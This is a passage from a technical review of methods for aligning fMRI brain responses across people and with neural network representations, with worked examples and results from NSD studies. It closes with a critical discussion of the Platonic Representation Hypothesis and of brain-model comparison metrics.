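4. Rotate everyone's data again, this time to fit the template from step 3, and average once more. The result defines the common space.

Haxby and colleagues then trained classifiers on some people's responses and tested them on another's. Classification in the common space was far better than after anatomical alignment, and as good as with classifiers trained on the person's own data. The rotations came from the film data, but they also worked in two separate experiments on recognising categories. The group-trained classifiers may have matched the within-person ones partly because they had many more scans to learn from.

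Hyperalignment keeps as many dimensions as there are voxels, including those that carry only noise. The shared response model of Chen and colleagues keeps far fewer. For person *i*, it writes the table of responses (voxels by moments) as

Xᵢ = WᵢS + Eᵢ

S is a short list of features for each moment, the same for everyone. Wᵢ describes how person *i*'s voxels express those features, and Eᵢ is whatever remains. The columns of Wᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so multiplying by Wᵢᵀ recovers the features from the voxels.

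For example, suppose there are two features, faces and scenery, and one moment of the film has the values (3, 1). The first person has three voxels, of which one follows faces, one follows scenery and one follows neither, so the response is (3, 1, 0). The second person has two voxels that mix the features, with W₂ = [[0.6, 0.8], [0.8, −0.6]], so the response is (2.6, 1.8). W₂ᵀ turns (2.6, 1.8) back into (3, 1), and W₁ then turns (3, 1) into the first person's response, even though the two responses have different lengths and look unrelated.

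Fitting alternates between updating S and updating each Wᵢ. With every Wᵢ fixed, S is the average of WᵢᵀXᵢ across people. With S fixed, each Wᵢ comes from a singular value decomposition, as in Procrustes analysis. Chen and colleagues fitted the model on half of the film in the *Sherlock* data and tested it on the other half. With 50 features for a region of 813 voxels, the correlation between the two groups was 33% higher than with the heaviest blurring. To add a new person, researchers keep S fixed and estimate only that person's W.

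The weakness of both methods is that the new person must still watch the same film. In NSD, a method based on shared stimuli cannot use most of each person's photographs for alignment, because nobody else saw them.

### Relative representations across people

Relative representations also need shared photographs, but they don't need a rotation. Maiorca's thesis describes a test on all eight NSD participants. For each person and each half of the brain, a small network learned to predict the photographs' labels from the fMRI responses. Maiorca and his co-authors then described each response by its cosine similarities to the same person's responses to 300 shared photographs.

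The mean reciprocal rank between people ranged from 0.07 to 0.19. It would be 0.20 if the right photograph always ranked fifth. The thesis doesn't give the number of candidates, so these scores can't be compared with chance. Relative representations did clearly better than the networks' ordinary embeddings, whether or not the researchers first compressed those embeddings to 300 numbers, so the anchors do carry some information between people. The scores are still low, and noise is a likely reason, since each of the 300 coordinates depends on the measured response to a single anchor photograph.

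### Using an image model in place of shared photographs

When only one of two people has seen a photograph, an encoding model can predict the other's response to it. *Functional Brain-to-Brain Transformation with No Shared Data* (Wasserman, Beliy and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate encoding model for each person and used these models to build three kinds of training examples.

| Photograph | First person's response | Second person's response |
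|---|---|---|
| Seen only by the first person | Recorded | Predicted |
| Seen only by the second person | Predicted | Recorded |
| Seen by neither | Predicted | Predicted |

They then fitted a linear map from the first person's responses to the second's and tested it on 300 photographs that both had actually seen. They scored it by the correlation between the translated and recorded responses, and repeated this for all 56 ordered pairs of NSD participants.

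With 700 shared photographs and no predictions, the average was 0.429. With 700 unshared photographs, plus 6,000 that nobody in the study had seen, it was 0.407, and with 1,600 unshared ones it was 0.435. A shared photograph therefore helps more than an unshared one, but unshared ones are much easier to obtain. The maps also clearly outperformed anatomical alignment, even with 200 unshared photographs. Wasserman and colleagues also linked people from different datasets, using data from a participant scanned at 7 tesla to improve the encoding model of someone scanned at 3 tesla on different pictures.

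*Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (Papathanasiou, Achterberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the image model more directly. A separate encoder for each person compresses fMRI responses into a shared latent space, and a single decoder reconstructs the features that the image classifier ResNet-50 computes for the photograph the person saw. Because everyone shares the decoder, two people who saw similar photographs must produce similar embeddings. When the ResNet-50 had random weights instead, responses from different people no longer grouped by category.

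They compared this with the shared response model and Procrustes analysis, which they fitted on 872 photographs that everyone had seen. They tested on 128 others that four people had seen. With 32 dimensions, one person's embedding retrieved another's for the same photograph 46.2% of the time, against 21.8% for the shared response model, 18.4% for Procrustes analysis and 0.8% by chance. With the older methods, agreement between people was also much lower on the test photographs than on the ones used for fitting. But the results depend on the number of dimensions. When Papathanasiou and colleagues translated responses between people and passed them to a frozen MindEye2 decoder, using 512 dimensions, their lead over the shared response model shrank to 3.4 points in one retrieval direction (86.5% against 83.1%), and they were behind in the other (76.3% against 81.1%).

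Papathanasiou and colleagues acknowledge that such a space can hold only structure that the image model also has. If two people's brains share structure that ResNet-50 lacks, this method won't find it.

### A decoder for someone never scanned before

The methods above all need scans from both people. *ZEBRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) dropped that requirement by training one decoder on seven NSD participants and testing it on the eighth without any adjustment. It repeated this with each of the four participants with complete data as the test person.

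ZEBRA splits each embedding of a brain response into a part that should be the same for everyone and a remainder. During training, a small network learns to predict from the common part whose brain the response came from, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. A contrastive loss pulls the common part towards the photograph's CLIP embedding. At test time, only the common part guides the image generator.

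The ZEBRA paper reports how closely the reconstructed pictures match the photographs, but not retrieval. In a two-way comparison using CLIP, where chance is 50%, ZEBRA's reconstructions matched the right photograph 71.5% of the time. An ordinary decoder tested in the same way reached 62.5%, and MindEye2 reached 79.2% with one hour of the person's own data and 93.0% with forty. So ZEBRA picks up something common to all eight people, but an hour of the person's own data still gives better results. Training on more people raised the score for the first participant from 63.7% with four other people to 72.3% with seven, with no sign of levelling off.

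Wang and colleagues also point out that ZEBRA, with an average of 0.375, is about as good as a fully trained system on SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images look. This is weak evidence, because in a control by Jassim and colleagues, reconstructions from real brain data had an SSIM of 0.354, while those from input with every voxel set to zero had 0.350.

BRAID-fMRI's test on left-out datasets also involved people the decoder had never met, but it reported only relative gains.

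### Matching two spaces by shape alone

The methods described so far link two brains through a film, a list of photographs or an image model. Unpaired alignment uses only the shape of each representation space. The recent work began with text. In 2025, Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris presented vec2vec, which translates one text model's embeddings into another's space without paired texts. Guy Dar's mini-vec2vec (2025) does this with a linear map.

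Similarities within each space can help match points between spaces, even without a single known pair. Suppose one model's embeddings fall into three groups, which we know are animals, food and vehicles. Another model's embeddings also fall into three groups, P, Q and R, whose contents we don't know.

| Pair of groups, first model | Similarity | Pair of groups, second model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
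| Animals and food | 0.60 | P and Q | 0.28 |
| Animals and vehicles | 0.10 | P and R | 0.62 |
| Food and vehicles | 0.30 | Q and R | 0.12 |

Animals belong to both the most similar pair and the least similar one. In the second model only R does, so R must be animals, P must be food and Q must be vehicles. With this matching, the squared differences between the similarities add up to 0.0012, compared with 0.405 if we match animals to P, food to Q and vehicles to R. The method needs some irregularity in the similarities. If food and animals were equally similar to vehicles, we couldn't use the table to tell food from animals.

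Marcos-Manchón and colleagues describe the full procedure as they adapted it from mini-vec2vec.

1. Sort the embeddings in each space into clusters, using an algorithm called k-means that groups points around a set of centres.
2. Match the centres in one space to the centres in the other, so that the similarities among them agree as closely as possible.
3. Treat the matched centres as rough anchors, and describe every item by its similarities to them. This is a relative representation with anchors that nobody had to supply.
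4. For each item in the first space, find the items in the second with the most similar descriptions, and average them to make a stand-in partner.
5. Fit an orthogonal map to these pairs by Procrustes analysis.
6. Rotate the first space with this map, look for each item's nearest neighbours again, refit the map, and mix the result with the previous one. Repeat many times.

Step 2 is the most likely to fail. Forty clusters can be matched in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways, too many to check, so the algorithm searches for a good matching and may settle on a bad one. Starting it several times from different random clusterings helps avoid this. The later steps can repair a mostly correct matching, but a badly wrong one usually leads to a badly wrong map.

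### Eight brains, no shared photographs

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, including one of vec2vec's inventors, tried this on all eight NSD participants. Raw fMRI responses are too noisy for it, so the team first trained an encoder for each person, using only that person's brain data and a record of which responses were to the same photograph.

They weight each voxel by how consistently it responds across showings, then compress the roughly 85,000 weighted voxels (a finer grid than most studies use) to 768 numbers that keep most of the variation. They then look for the 128 weighted sums of these numbers that agree best from one showing to the next. A small network makes a final correction, trained with a contrastive loss in which the correct match for a response is another response to the same photograph. The process uses no images, captions or image models.

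The encoder removes a lot of noise. When a person's response to one showing of a photograph was used to find their response to another showing of it, among 515 photographs, top-1 accuracy averaged 0.82 with the encoder and 0.07 with the ordinary responses. With the encoder, accuracy ranged from 0.99 for the first participant to 0.62 for the eighth.

For the alignment, they used only photographs that had each been seen by just one person. They ran the procedure ten times for every ordered pair of people, then chose among the runs without using any correct answers, by checking whether the maps agreed with one another. In two dimensions, for example, if the map from A to B is a rotation of 90° and the map from B to C is a rotation of 30°, the map from A to C should be a rotation of about 120°. A candidate of 115° is therefore more believable than one of 300°. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues chose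 the most consistent set of 56 maps, one for each ordered pair. When they repeated the selection 100 times, they got the same set 63 times, and the others performed almost identically.

They tested the maps on the same 515 photographs, which all eight people had seen. For each photograph, they used its embedding in one person's space, averaged over the three showings, to try to retrieve the embedding of the same photograph in another person's space. The table gives averages over all 56 ordered pairs of people.

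| What links the two people | Mean rank | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (compressed responses compared directly) | 189 | 0.007 |
| A language model, through captions | 7.9 | 0.35 |
| An image model (the best of three) | 5.5 | 0.48 |
| The shape of the two spaces | 2.7 | 0.78 |
| The shape of all eight spaces together | 2.1 | 0.82 |
| Up to 485 shared photographs, orthogonal map | 1.7 | 0.88 |
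| Up to 485 shared photographs, ridge regression | 1.6 | 0.89 |
| Chance | 258 | 0.002 |

Doing without shared photographs therefore costs about ten percentage points for a pair of people. Part of that comes back when everyone is joined in a single space. For this step, the researchers look for one rotation per person, R₁ to R₈, such that the map from person *s* to person *t* is approximately

R(s→t) ≈ RₛRₜᵀ

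One rotates person *s* into the common space and from there into person *t*'s space. Eight rotations must fit 56 separately estimated maps, so errors in individual maps tend to cancel. Top-1 accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

The rows for image and language models understate those methods because they started from compressed responses, while the methods in the rows below started from embeddings that the encoder had already denoised. Denoising seems to matter more than the choice of alignment method. Papathanasiou and colleagues used 872 shared photographs for their Procrustes analysis and reached 18.4% among 128 candidates. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used at most 485 and reached 88% among 515. The two studies used different brain regions and numbers of dimensions, but such a large gap suggests that the rotation is fairly easy to find once the noise is gone.

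Retrieval also varies between pairs of people, which the average doesn't show. After joining, the first and second participants retrieve each other's photographs almost perfectly, with a mean rank of 1.04, but the mean rank from the second participant to the fifth is 4.56. The average top-1 accuracy stays between 0.80 and 0.85 when any one person's pairs are left out. With only eight people, though, a ninth person's result is more uncertain than that range suggests, and the paper's interval for variation across people is 0.73 to 0.91.

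The score of 0.82 between people uses embeddings averaged over three showings, while the 0.82 within a person uses single showings. The equal scores therefore don't show that translating between people loses nothing.

### Predicting another person's voxels

To test how much of the measured response is preserved in translation between people, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues fitted a ridge regression for each of four people to predict that person's voxel responses from their embeddings in the common space. They then applied each regression to other people's embeddings of the 515 test photographs, without refitting anything.

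For each voxel, they correlated the predicted and recorded responses across photographs. The average correlation was 0.350 with someone else's embeddings and 0.431 with the person's own, so translation kept about 81% of the correlation, or roughly two thirds of the variance explained.

Embeddings from any of the other seven people gave similar predictions for the seventh participant, with correlations between 0.295 and 0.309, compared with 0.376 for the participant's own embeddings. One would expect this if the common space holds a core that all eight people share and each person's own embeddings add something the others lack. That addition could be a real individual difference in how the brain responds, or a part of the signal that the other encoders failed to extract.

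### Running one person's decoder on another

In October 2026, Jassim and colleagues asked whether an entire decoder could transfer between people in this way. They used one encoder for each of the four participants with complete data. Each encoder divides the cortex into 500 regions and produces a 512-number embedding of each region. It is trained by hiding some regions of the brain's response to one showing of a photograph and predicting those regions' embeddings for a different showing of the same photograph.

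The full embedding has 256,000 numbers, which is too many for a single rotation, so they fitted a separate one for each region, using the method of Marcos-Manchón and colleagues. They first rescaled the embeddings so that every direction had the same spread. The alignment needs no shared photographs or image model, but it does rely on a standard anatomical atlas to match regions, so region 12 in one brain always maps to region 12 in the other.

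With only the 66 regions in visual cortex, one person's averaged response to a photograph retrieved another person's response to the same photograph from among 1,000 with a top-1 accuracy of 0.59, where chance is 0.001. This accuracy depended heavily on how the encoder was trained. When it learned to predict hidden regions from the same showing of a photograph, alignment failed completely. Using two different showings raised top-1 accuracy to 0.05, and also scoring the predictions for regions that were not hidden raised it to 0.45. Weighting reliable voxels and rescaling brought it to 0.59.

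They then fitted MindEye2's output stage to one person's embeddings, froze it, and ran it on another person's aligned embeddings. The table gives averages over the 12 ordered pairs of people, or over the four people when there was no transfer. There were 300 candidates, so chance is 0.33%.

| Input to the decoder | Image retrieval | Brain retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's responses | 97.2% | 97.3% |
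| Another person's responses, aligned | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| Another person's responses, aligned, visual regions only | 62.4% | 71.0% |
| Another person's responses, not aligned, visual regions only | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| The same person's responses, shuffled between photographs | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| A blank response (all zeros) | 0.3% | undefined |

The column labels may be swapped, but the conclusion holds either way. A decoder built for one person works on another after alignment, with roughly a quarter less accuracy, but is useless without alignment. The last two rows show that the score comes from the brain data. A blank input always gives the same embedding, so the decoder picks the same photograph every time and is right once in 300 tries. Brain retrieval is undefined for blank inputs because all the candidates are identical.

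Accuracy again depends heavily on the pair of participants. Between the first two, the decoder scored 94% to 98% in both kinds of retrieval, nearly as high as within one person. When the fifth or seventh participant's responses went into the decoders of the first two, image retrieval was only 53% to 57%. The first two participants also stood out in the study by Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, which used a different encoder, so the cause is probably in the data. They also had the most consistent responses from one showing to the next.

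A second decoder used the CorText system to write captions. On CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and gives distinctive words more weight, it scored 0.67 within a person and 0.45 between people with the visual regions alone. Shuffled responses scored 0.06 and unaligned ones 0.00. Including the other regions lowered the score between people to 0.39 but improved image retrieval. Jassim and colleagues suggest that the image decoder can learn to ignore poorly aligned regions, while the caption decoder gives each region a fixed weight.

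The unaligned captions shared almost no words with what people had written, yet CLIP's rating of how well a caption fits its photograph gave them 0.50, not far below the 0.63 for captions decoded within a person. Reporting only that rating would have made a failed system look partly successful.

### What the transfer depends on

Neither study requires the new person to see particular photographs, but neither reduces scanning time, because each encoder was trained on up to 40 sessions of that person's own data. The 69.1% reported by Jassim and colleagues therefore shouldn't be read as an improvement on MindEye2's 57.4%, which required only one hour of scanning. Nobody has yet shown how well unpaired alignment works with only an hour of data from the new person. Papathanasiou and colleagues report that a new person can be added to their common space with about a tenth of NSD's scanning time,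 but their method relies on an image model.

The training also needs several responses to the same photograph, because neither encoder can otherwise separate signal from noise. Each picture appears only once in many fMRI datasets. Jassim and colleagues say they still have to try data without repetitions, noisier methods such as EEG, and people whose data are worse than those of NSD's eight carefully selected participants.

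The choice of photographs also makes alignment easier. Two NSD participants saw different pictures, but from the same 40 or so groups that Shirakawa and colleagues identified, with zebras, surfers, pizzas and aeroplanes in similar proportions. Every cluster in one brain therefore has a true counterpart in the other, which is close to ideal for a method that begins by matching clusters. If one person had seen only landscapes and the other only faces, there would be little to match. The original promise of unpaired alignment was to combine datasets with different pictures, and neither study has tested that.

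Both studies used the same encoder design, training objective and settings for everyone. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues say they have not separated the effect of this shared design from that of the brains. The design cannot explain the retrieval scores by itself, because an encoder receives only voxel values, with no label marking which pattern belongs to the zebra. It could explain why a rotation is enough, if the training pushes any set of responses to similar pictures into a similar overall shape. Alignment failed on raw responses, but this doesn't settle the question, since noise would also make it fail. Two people's tables of distances had an average correlation of 0.63, so their spaces are alike but far from identical.

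### Privacy

Until recently, a person's brain responses were hard to decode without their help, because a decoder needed to know which pictures they had seen. Unpaired alignment removes this safeguard in principle. Given enough recordings and a note of which ones were repeats, someone could align a stranger's responses to those of a person with a trained decoder, then decode them without any record of the pictures. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues warn that such methods raise concerns about neural privacy if researchers apply them to sensitive data without consent, and they call for explicit consent, careful data governance and safeguards against misuse. Wang and colleagues ask for ethical and regulatory rules alongside the technical work. Jassim and colleagues see no specific ethical concerns in their contribution, since they used public data from participants who had agreed to take part.

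The practical risk is small for now, because the new person has to lie still in a scanner for many hours and look at repeated photographs. Scans that people have already donated are a more immediate problem. Participants who agreed to share their data may have assumed that little could be learned from the recordings without the list of pictures, which is no longer a safe assumption for a dataset like NSD.

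## Does successful alignment show that brains and models represent alike?

Using a map fitted between brain activity and a model's representations, researchers can identify the photograph a person saw among hundreds of others, and in many studies a linear map is enough. They often treat this as evidence that brains and models represent the world in similar ways.

1. A simple map, fitted on some photographs, finds the right match for photographs left out of the fitting.
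2. The map could not do this unless the two systems arranged photographs in similar ways.
3. Two systems that arrange photographs in similar ways represent the world alike.

There is strong evidence that simple maps can link brain and model representations, at least for everyday photographs. It is much less clear that a map works only if the two representations are arranged similarly, or that a similar arrangement means the brain and the model share a representation.

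### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious version of the argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks are converging on one representation as they grow larger and learn more tasks, whether they learn from images or from text. This representation would be a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond to the images and text a network learns from.

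Their derivation starts from an idealised world in which events happen one after another, and each event produces one picture and one sentence. A contrastive learner that has to tell which observations occur close together in time ends up with embeddings *f* that satisfy, apart from a constant,

*f*(a) · *f*(b) = log [ P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is how often a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs overall. If leashes appear in 1% of all moments but in 20% of the moments near a dog, the dot product for "dog" and "leash" is log 20, or about 3. Since every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, these frequencies are the same in pictures and text. An image model and a text model should therefore end up with the same table of dot products, and two spaces with the same table differ only by a rotation or reflection.

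A photograph has many possible captions, and none of them conveys everything in it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation doesn't cover such cases, and suggest that the medium with less information limits how far two representations can agree. For real networks, they argue more generally that few representations can serve many tasks at once, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that training favours simple solutions.

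Huh and colleagues' main evidence uses a mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item, they find the ten nearest neighbours in each of two spaces and take the fraction that appear on both lists, then average over all items. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than those that did badly. They also compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Better language models agreed more with vision models, up to a score of 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. They leave open whether 0.16 is weak agreement or strong agreement lowered by noise.

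They discuss brains only briefly, arguing that brains and networks face the same problem of extracting structure from what they see, read and hear. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) takes the hypothesis to imply that whatever makes models more alike, such as size, ability and training on several media, should also make them more like brains. For vision, however, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, point to evidence that better performance no longer brings models closer to the brain.

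### How much do separately trained models agree?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the apparent convergence is an artefact of model size. Common similarity scores rise when embeddings have more dimensions, even if the embeddings are unrelated. Studies also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which gives deeper models more chances. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images many times, recalculated the best score each time, and found the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The calibrated score is

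(*s* − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

where *s* is the original score, and it is 0 if *s* falls below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a larger one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.42. Both have a calibrated score of 0.14, so the apparent improvement disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the similarity measure CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the items are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because spaces with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. As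 *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, the nearest-neighbour score does not constrain distances.

Even the agreement about neighbours depends on how many items there are. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the Wikipedia test with a much larger pool of candidates. The image model DINOv2 and a language model scored 0.135 in a pool of 1,024, but only 0.008 in a pool of 15 million. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools, so size alone doesn't explain the fall. In a small pool, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, but in a large one, an image model finds a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Agreement stayed stable when the neighbourhood always held the nearest 1% of the pool.

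On ImageNet photographs, longer captions improved agreement between image and language models only up to a length of 100 to 250 words. Agreement reached 83–92% of the level between vision models by CKA, which mostly reflects the largest differences between items, but only 51–58% by RSA, which compares all the distances. Koepke and colleagues conclude that representations of images and text share coarse categories but organise the detail differently. Their figures complicate this a little, because agreement on the order of photographs within a single category was 77–85% of the vision models' level, higher than agreement on all photographs together.

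Defenders of the hypothesis have answered some of these objections. Koepke and colleagues had found that recent language models no longer follow the trend of increasing agreement with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models and found that the trend depends on the captions. The correlation between a model's score on a general-knowledge exam and its agreement with an image model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement between separately trained image and language models was above 0.3 on two datasets, higher than between CLIP's image and text encoders, while agreement between models of the same medium was about 0.5. These tests used 1,024 image-caption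 pairs, so they don't answer the objection about larger pools.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) offers a different kind of support, based on how internal activity affects a model's output. For each word, the method finds the direction in a model's activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately aligns these directions between language and vision models. The researchers then rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to the activity for part of an image in a model that handles both pictures and text, which changed the object the model reported there. This intervention is better evidence than a similarity score, although a model that has itself learned from text is not fully independent of a text-only one.

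The claim of one common representation therefore looks too strong for present models, but the finding that separately trained models agree on broad groupings has held up. Most brain retrieval tests use 300 to 1,000 photographs from everyday life, which is closer in size to the small Wikipedia test than to the large one.

### A flexible map can create the match

A linear map can make two representation spaces match even if they organise the same items differently. In an invented example, the first number in both the model and the brain reflects the background, and the second reflects the object.

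| Photograph | Model | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Dog in snow | (10, 1) | (1, 10) |
| Dog on grass | (−10, 1) | (−1, 10) |
| Truck in snow | (10, −1) | (1, −10) |
| Truck on grass | (−10, −1) | (−1, −10) |

The model groups photographs by background, so the dog in snow is closest to the truck in snow. The brain groups them by object, so the dog in snow is closest to the dog on grass. A linear map that divides the background number by 10 and multiplies the object number by 10 turns every model embedding into the correct brain embedding. The two dog photographs are enough to fit this map, which then correctly predicts the brain embeddings of both truck photographs. This success on new photographs shows only that both systems contain information about background and object.

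Marcos-Manchón and colleagues compared a strict and a flexible map from the final-layer embeddings of four networks to each NSD participant's brain embeddings, which the study's encoders had learned without any image model. They fitted both maps on thousands of photographs that the participant had seen. The strict map was semi-orthogonal, which means a rotation that can also handle spaces with different numbers of dimensions. The flexible map was ridge regression. The table shows how well each map retrieved the brain embeddings of 515 new photographs, where chance is 0.002, and how well the distances matched, as measured by RSA.

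| Network | Top-1, near-rotation | Top-1, ridge | RSA, near-rotation | RSA, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (captions) | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| CLIP | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Vision transformer | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

DINOv2 and CLIP did about twice as well when the mapping could stretch and drop directions. But the best network still reached a top-1 accuracy of only 0.51, compared with 0.82 when one person's brain embeddings were used to retrieve another's after rotation into a common space. The maps between people were fitted without matched photographs, which should have put them at a disadvantage.

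The comparison is uneven, though. The brain spaces all came from one encoder design, which may have made them more alike, while the networks' embeddings did not. The researchers also used only each network's final layer, and Herbst and colleagues found that final layers never agree best between models. The gap between 0.51 and 0.82 therefore doesn't measure how much more alike two brains are than a brain and a model. The gain from ridge regression is easier to interpret, since both maps started from the same embeddings and had the same target. Image models contain much of the information in the brain embeddings but weight it differently.

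Some of the match exists before any fitting. Mao, Xu and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, 2025) broke networks' activity down into features, then paired each voxel in NSD with the single feature whose activity across photographs was most similar. For one version of CLIP, the average similarity was 0.23, compared with 0.28 for an encoding model trained on the same network. Choosing the best of CLIP's roughly 150,000 features is also a form of flexibility, because some would resemble any voxel by chance, but with about 9,000 photographs chance should produce a similarity of only about 0.05. The objection to flexible maps therefore weakens claims about overall arrangement more than claims about particular features.

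### Can researchers tell the best-fitting model from the right one?

If flexible maps make different models fit equally well, the best fit may not identify the model most like the brain. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this by creating data for which they knew the right answer. The original data came from an experiment in which people chose the odd one out of three pictures of objects.

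1. Take 20 vision models and fit a linear map from each to about 4.5 million human choices.
2. Pick one model and use its predictions to generate artificial choices, with as much randomness as human choices have.
3. Fit all 20 models to the artificial choices from scratch, including the one that generated them.
4. Check whether the generating model predicts new choices best.
5. Repeat with each model as the generator, using 30 different random selections of pictures.

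Guessing would identify the model that generated the data 5% of the time. The procedure identified it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices, less than 50% with 100,000, and less than 80% with 4.2 million. Limiting every model to 500 dimensions didn't help, and adding ten more models lowered accuracy to about 70%. The errors were systematic, because the procedure repeatedly selected one version of CLIP for data that other models had generated.

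Avitan and Golan traced part of the problem to the linear map, which moved all 20 models towards the same human-like arrangement. The models that moved furthest were the hardest to identify. Without the fitted map, the models were easier to tell apart but predicted human choices much less well. Predicting choices accurately therefore conflicts with identifying models, though a researcher who wants only good predictions has no reason to give up the flexible map.

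The study used choices, which provide one number per picture, while a brain scan provides thousands. Avitan and Golan say they can't infer how severe the problem is for neural data. Real comparisons are also harder because no candidate model is the brain. High accuracy on new pictures is still good evidence that a model is useful for prediction, but a small lead over other models is weak evidence that it is more like a person.

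### Structure that comes from the target

If a decoder trained to match CLIP's embeddings worked perfectly, the distances between its outputs would be exactly those between CLIP's embeddings of the photographs, whatever the distances between the brain's responses. Comparing the outputs with CLIP, or comparing the outputs of two people's decoders, would then reveal CLIP's organisation.

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues' comparisons between people show signs of this. When they used ridge regression to predict a network's embeddings from each person's responses, retrieval between people was worse than with their own encoders, but the distances agreed better.

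| Space for comparing people | Top-1 accuracy | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (captions) | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| CLIP | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Vision transformer | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Brain data alone | 0.78 | 0.63 |

In the language model's space, distances between photographs were the most similar across people, but retrieval was the worst. The collapse that Shirakawa and colleagues described, in which ridge predictions vary along only a few directions, could explain this. Two people's distances would then look alike even if the predictions had lost much of what distinguishes one photograph from another. Some of the high RSA may also come from noise removal, which is a legitimate reason for distances to become more consistent.

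A common design can also make representations similar without any common target. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, against 0.612 for trained models. High similarity can therefore exist before a model has learned anything. The shared encoder design in brain studies may likewise account for some of the similarity they find, although untrained language models and trained fMRI encoders are very different systems.

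Defenders can reply that a decoder's target does not contain information about which photograph a person saw. Decoders score at chance on shuffled brain data, so each response must contain information about its own photograph. Successful alignment therefore shows that brain responses contain enough information to locate a photograph within CLIP's arrangement. Testing whether the cortex arranges photographs in the same way requires distances that CLIP did not help produce.

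### The right picture at the wrong distance

Retrieval can succeed even if distances are badly preserved. In the example with dogs and trucks, the best rotation leaves the model's coordinates unchanged. The model's dog in snow then has a cosine similarity of 0.20 to the brain's dog in snow, 0 to the dog on grass and the truck in snow, and −0.20 to the truck on grass. Retrieval finds the right match for all four photographs, so top-1 accuracy is 100%. But the correlation between the two tables of ordinary distances is about −0.5, because the pairs that are close in one space are far apart in the other.

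Marcos-Manchón and colleagues found a milder version of this within single brains. Their encoders matched showings of the same photograph with a top-1 accuracy of 0.82, but the RSA was only 0.53. Even for the first two participants, whose retrieval was almost perfect, RSA was about 0.6. The two measures can also rank methods in opposite orders. A linear method for finding signals shared between showings had a top-1 accuracy of 0.60 and an RSA of 0.21, while predicting a vision transformer's embeddings gave a lower accuracy of 0.32 but a higher RSA of 0.53.

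The RSA of 0.53 could come from noise, even if a person's brain arranges the photographs the same way at each showing. Noise in single responses changes every distance a little, which lowers the correlation between the tables, but the right photograph may still be closer than the 514 others. Poorly preserved distances could also reflect a real difference in organisation, and retrieval scores can't separate the two explanations. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that direct tests of distances would be needed to show that two spaces have nearly the same shape. Their retrieval results do support the narrower claim that individual photographs keep recognisable positions relative to one another.

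### Does a model match a brain as well as another brain does?

Since no two brains are identical, a perfect match is too much to ask of a model. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose using the difference between individuals as the standard. Researchers choose a measure of dissimilarity M and calculate two sets of values:

- M(brain *i*, brain *j*) for every pair of individuals
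- M(model, brain *i*) for every individual

A statistical test then checks whether the two sets of distances could come from the same distribution. The model passes if the test finds no difference and the model's distances from brains are not systematically larger than the distances between brains. A model of a whole person or animal must also match its behaviour. Both kinds of comparison need a correction for measurement noise.

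By this standard, existing models do well on some of the best-known datasets. Feather and colleagues report that model predictions of monkey IT activity and of human fMRI responses to natural images reach about 90% of the consistency between individuals. Results for the mouse visual cortex are similar. The best models fall far short in a frontal area of the monkey brain, and RSA shows a clear gap for human responses to sound. Feather and colleagues argue that the field needs new datasets, because further gains on the nearly saturated datasets would mean little. They also doubt that ability alone will make models brain-like, since the best way to encode information depends on physical constraints that differ between brains and computers.

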